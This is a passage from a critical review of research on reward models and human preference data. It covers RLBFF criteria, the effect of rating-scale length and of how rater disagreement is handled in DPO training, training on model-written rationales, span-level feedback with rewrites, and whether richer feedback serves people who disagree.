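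Preference strengths differed by the company that recruited the annotators. Scale AI's annotators mostly called one answer "better", while Translated's, who judged the multilingual prompts, more often gave slight preferences. The researchers suggest that the companies trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. In either case, a loss scaled by preference strength would give the Scale AI judgments more influence.

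*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) returned to written feedback, using an AI model to extract yes-or-no criteria from people's comments, such as whether an answer is clear or its code is readable. The reward model then learned to predict whether an answer meets a given criterion. The researchers chose yes or no because people may not agree on where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins. They report that models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. The *RLBFF* models reached 86.2% on RM-Bench, a harder replacement for RewardBench, compared with 82.4% for the best standard reward model from *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

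This is a better result for human text than the earlier justifications achieved, perhaps because the researchers' model didn't have to imitate anyone's prose. However, the researchers kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar, which cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. This filter would remove Ana's "short", Ben's "affirms faith" and Chandra's "imposes religion", since no two of them are similar, whereas CoVal's full rubrics keep such criteria.

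Some reward models now write an assessment before giving a verdict. *RRC* (2026) trains models of this kind on the human feedback in HelpSteer3 and compares them with ordinary reward models trained on the choices alone. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) first trains a model to reason about stories, then trains it on preference pairs. Several AI models voted on many of those pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs on which the models largely agreed.

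### Do more steps on a scale help?

To test the effect of scale length, Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on three versions of their toxicity ratings. They then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

| Scale | Fall in toxicity compared with the untrained models |
|---|---|
| Five steps | 0.242 |
| Three steps | 0.225 |
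| Two steps | 0.198 |

The fall was 22% larger with five steps than with two. Ali and colleagues conclude that reducing feedback to binary choices wastes information.

But everyone in the study used the full scale, and the researchers converted those ratings to shorter scales afterwards. For the three-step version, they merged "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". For the two-step version, they also dropped every neutral rating. People who have only two options might think harder about borderline cases, or answer them at random, and converted ratings can't show which. The researchers acknowledge that the conversion may not preserve what people meant, and recommend collecting ratings on each scale directly.

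The amount of training data may also explain much of the result. Ali and colleagues formed training pairs by comparing the ratings of two answers, and DPO uses only which answer was rated higher. The model therefore doesn't learn how large the difference was, and the main effect of a five-step scale is to produce fewer ties. If people spread their ratings evenly over the five steps, two randomly chosen ratings would differ 80% of the time. After merging to three steps, they would differ 64% of the time, and after removing the neutral ratings, only 32% of the original comparisons would yield a usable pair. The researchers equalised the number of ratings when they compared demographic groups but don't describe doing so for the scales. Training on equal numbers of pairs would show whether a finer scale has any advantage besides producing more pairs.

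The paper gives almost the same p-value for five steps against two (0.0141) as for five against three (0.0140), although the first difference is more than twice as large, so one of the p-values may be a misprint. The AI judge also agreed with two human experts only 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, which makes the difference of 0.017 between five steps and three hard to trust.

The experiment supports using a five-step scale instead of a two-step one when people score one answer at a time. Because it didn't include pairwise choice, it provides little evidence about whether scores or pairwise choices train a better model. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the apparent winner depended partly on the format in which people judged the results.

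### Keeping every rating

Ali and colleagues also varied what they did when people disagreed about an answer:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

They argue that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training. The comparison between keeping every rating and keeping only unanimous ones is the least informative, because the two datasets differ so much in size. Keeping everything gives 5,475 ratings. If people were unanimous on about 15% of the 1,761 answers, as they were across all five qualities, only about 260 would remain.

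Comparing averaging with majority vote is a fairer test, since both leave one label for each answer. Averaging did clearly better, probably because three people often pick three different steps on a five-step scale. When that happened there was no majority, and the researchers broke the tie at random, which would explain why majority vote did hardly better than one person's rating. An average of 1, 2 and 4 still shows that people leaned towards the low end. The evidence for this advantage of scores over categories is more convincing than the result for scale length.

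These findings seem to conflict with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where removing disagreement helped, but the two studies removed different data and measured success differently. Wang and colleagues kept three judgments of most pairs and cut the extremes, while the unanimity rule discarded most of the data. Wang and colleagues measured success against a fixed set of correct choices, and the other study measured it by a lower average toxicity score.

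A model trained on every rating may still not satisfy everyone who gave one. If one person finds an answer toxic and another doesn't, the resulting pairs can pull a single model in opposite directions, and it still ends up with one way of responding.

### Training on machine-written reasons

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added a reason to each preference pair and trained the chatbot to explain the choice as well as to favour the chosen answer. Their loss is

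DPO loss − γ × log P(reason | prompt, both answers, choice)

where γ sets how much the reasons count. The two parts share one network, so learning to explain that an answer is better because it is concise can also make the network's own answers more concise.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on up to 12,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, and GPT-4o judged the answers. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time, while the version with reasons needed about 3,000 and eventually exceeded 66%. In direct comparisons, the version with reasons beat ordinary DPO more than 60% of the time on both datasets. Its answers were much shorter, averaging 364 characters against 2,021 on the first dataset, so a bias towards long answers in the AI judge can't explain the gain.

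However, a language model wrote the reasons after the researchers told it which answer had won, so they contain no information about why any person preferred that answer. The gain shows that plausible explanations can help a model learn, but it is not evidence for paying people to write their reasons.

Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasons mattered by shuffling them so that each accompanied the wrong pair of answers. The model trained on shuffled reasons beat the original version less than 1% of the time, and one trained on reasons with reversed meanings beat it 10% of the time. Relevance matters, but less than these results suggest, because training a chatbot to write irrelevant text can also damage its answers. A better control would use comments that describe the two answers accurately but don't explain the choice.

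The model also learned faster from vague reasons than from detailed ones. The researchers suggest that general points such as clarity and directness recur across many prompts, so the model can reuse them. Detailed reasons would be more useful for studying disagreement, because "clear and direct" could describe both the religious answer and the secular one.

### Highlighted passages with reasons

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* used the marked passages and the reasons for them to create new training answers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote its own answers, one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite was paired with the version before it as the preferred answer, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

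Four people compared the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts. The researchers converted these 263 comparisons to Elo scores, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 1383 |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 |
| First rewrite only | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
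| Sample of the step-by-step rewrites | 277 | 1620 |
| All step-by-step rewrites | 1,303 | 1634 |

The lead of 169 points over A/B choices implies a win rate of about 73%, but the margin of error runs from 51% to 81%. An AI judge that made many more comparisons found a larger lead. Adding highlights and reasons took annotators little extra time, 455 seconds per pair of answers compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone.

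The comparison wasn't quite even, because the models trained on rewrites, unlike the A/B model, had first learned to imitate the final rewrites. That step alone left the Elo score almost unchanged, at 1377, though it may have made the later training more effective. The two approaches also used different losses, each chosen for its results on separate test data.

More importantly, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from human feedback. A rewrite can be better than both original answers, whereas an A/B choice can only favour one of them. The same Llama model might have improved its answers without any highlights, and the researchers had not yet tested feedback written by the model itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on improved answers, but weaker evidence that the human reasons themselves helped.

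The annotators almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. Each chain of rewrites follows one person's feedback, so the method could in principle train a different model for each annotator, but the researchers pooled all the chains to train one.

### Does richer feedback help a model serve people who disagree?

These experiments measure gains in an average or in agreement with a single answer key, neither of which shows whether people with different preferences get better answers. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a prompt and 40% a religious one. A reward model that gives everyone the same ranking can predict at most 60% of their choices, while one that is given each person's preference could predict nearly all of them. Both could score 100% on prompts where everybody agrees, so a benchmark built from agreed answers can't distinguish them.

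Ali and colleagues come closest to testing this by training separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal participants' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar, at 0.046. The choice of raters changed toxicity about as much as the number of steps on the scale did.

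The gaps suggest that the groups ranked some answers differently, because a group that only gave higher ratings overall would still rank the answers in the same order and produce nearly the same training pairs. Differences in ties or careless ratings could also contribute.

This still doesn't show that the models served their groups. GPT-4o-mini judged all the models by one definition of emotional awareness, which may be closer to the views of liberal and White participants. Conservative participants might have preferred the model trained on conservative ratings, but the researchers didn't ask them. The researchers also didn't vary the scale within each group, so the experiment can't show whether finer ratings help a group's model more than coarse ones.

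Chen and colleagues tested the stated priorities in PRISM and found that they did not improve predictions for individuals. Written reasons might do better because they concern particular answers. Zhang and colleagues included them in Community Alignment partly to support training methods that use natural language. But reasons can't make up for candidate answers that are too similar, as they often were in PRISM.

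The yes-or-no criteria in *RLBFF* offer another option, because a user can tell the reward model which one to apply. Ben could ask it to favour answers that affirm faith, and Chandra could ask for the opposite. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 487 items to test whether their reward models follow such instructions, covering qualities such as repetition and missing information. They kept only judgments on which all three annotators agreed, so the benchmark measures how well a model applies criteria that people understand in the same way. Ben and Chandra might not agree on what counts as affirming faith, so the benchmark may not show how well a model would apply that criterion.
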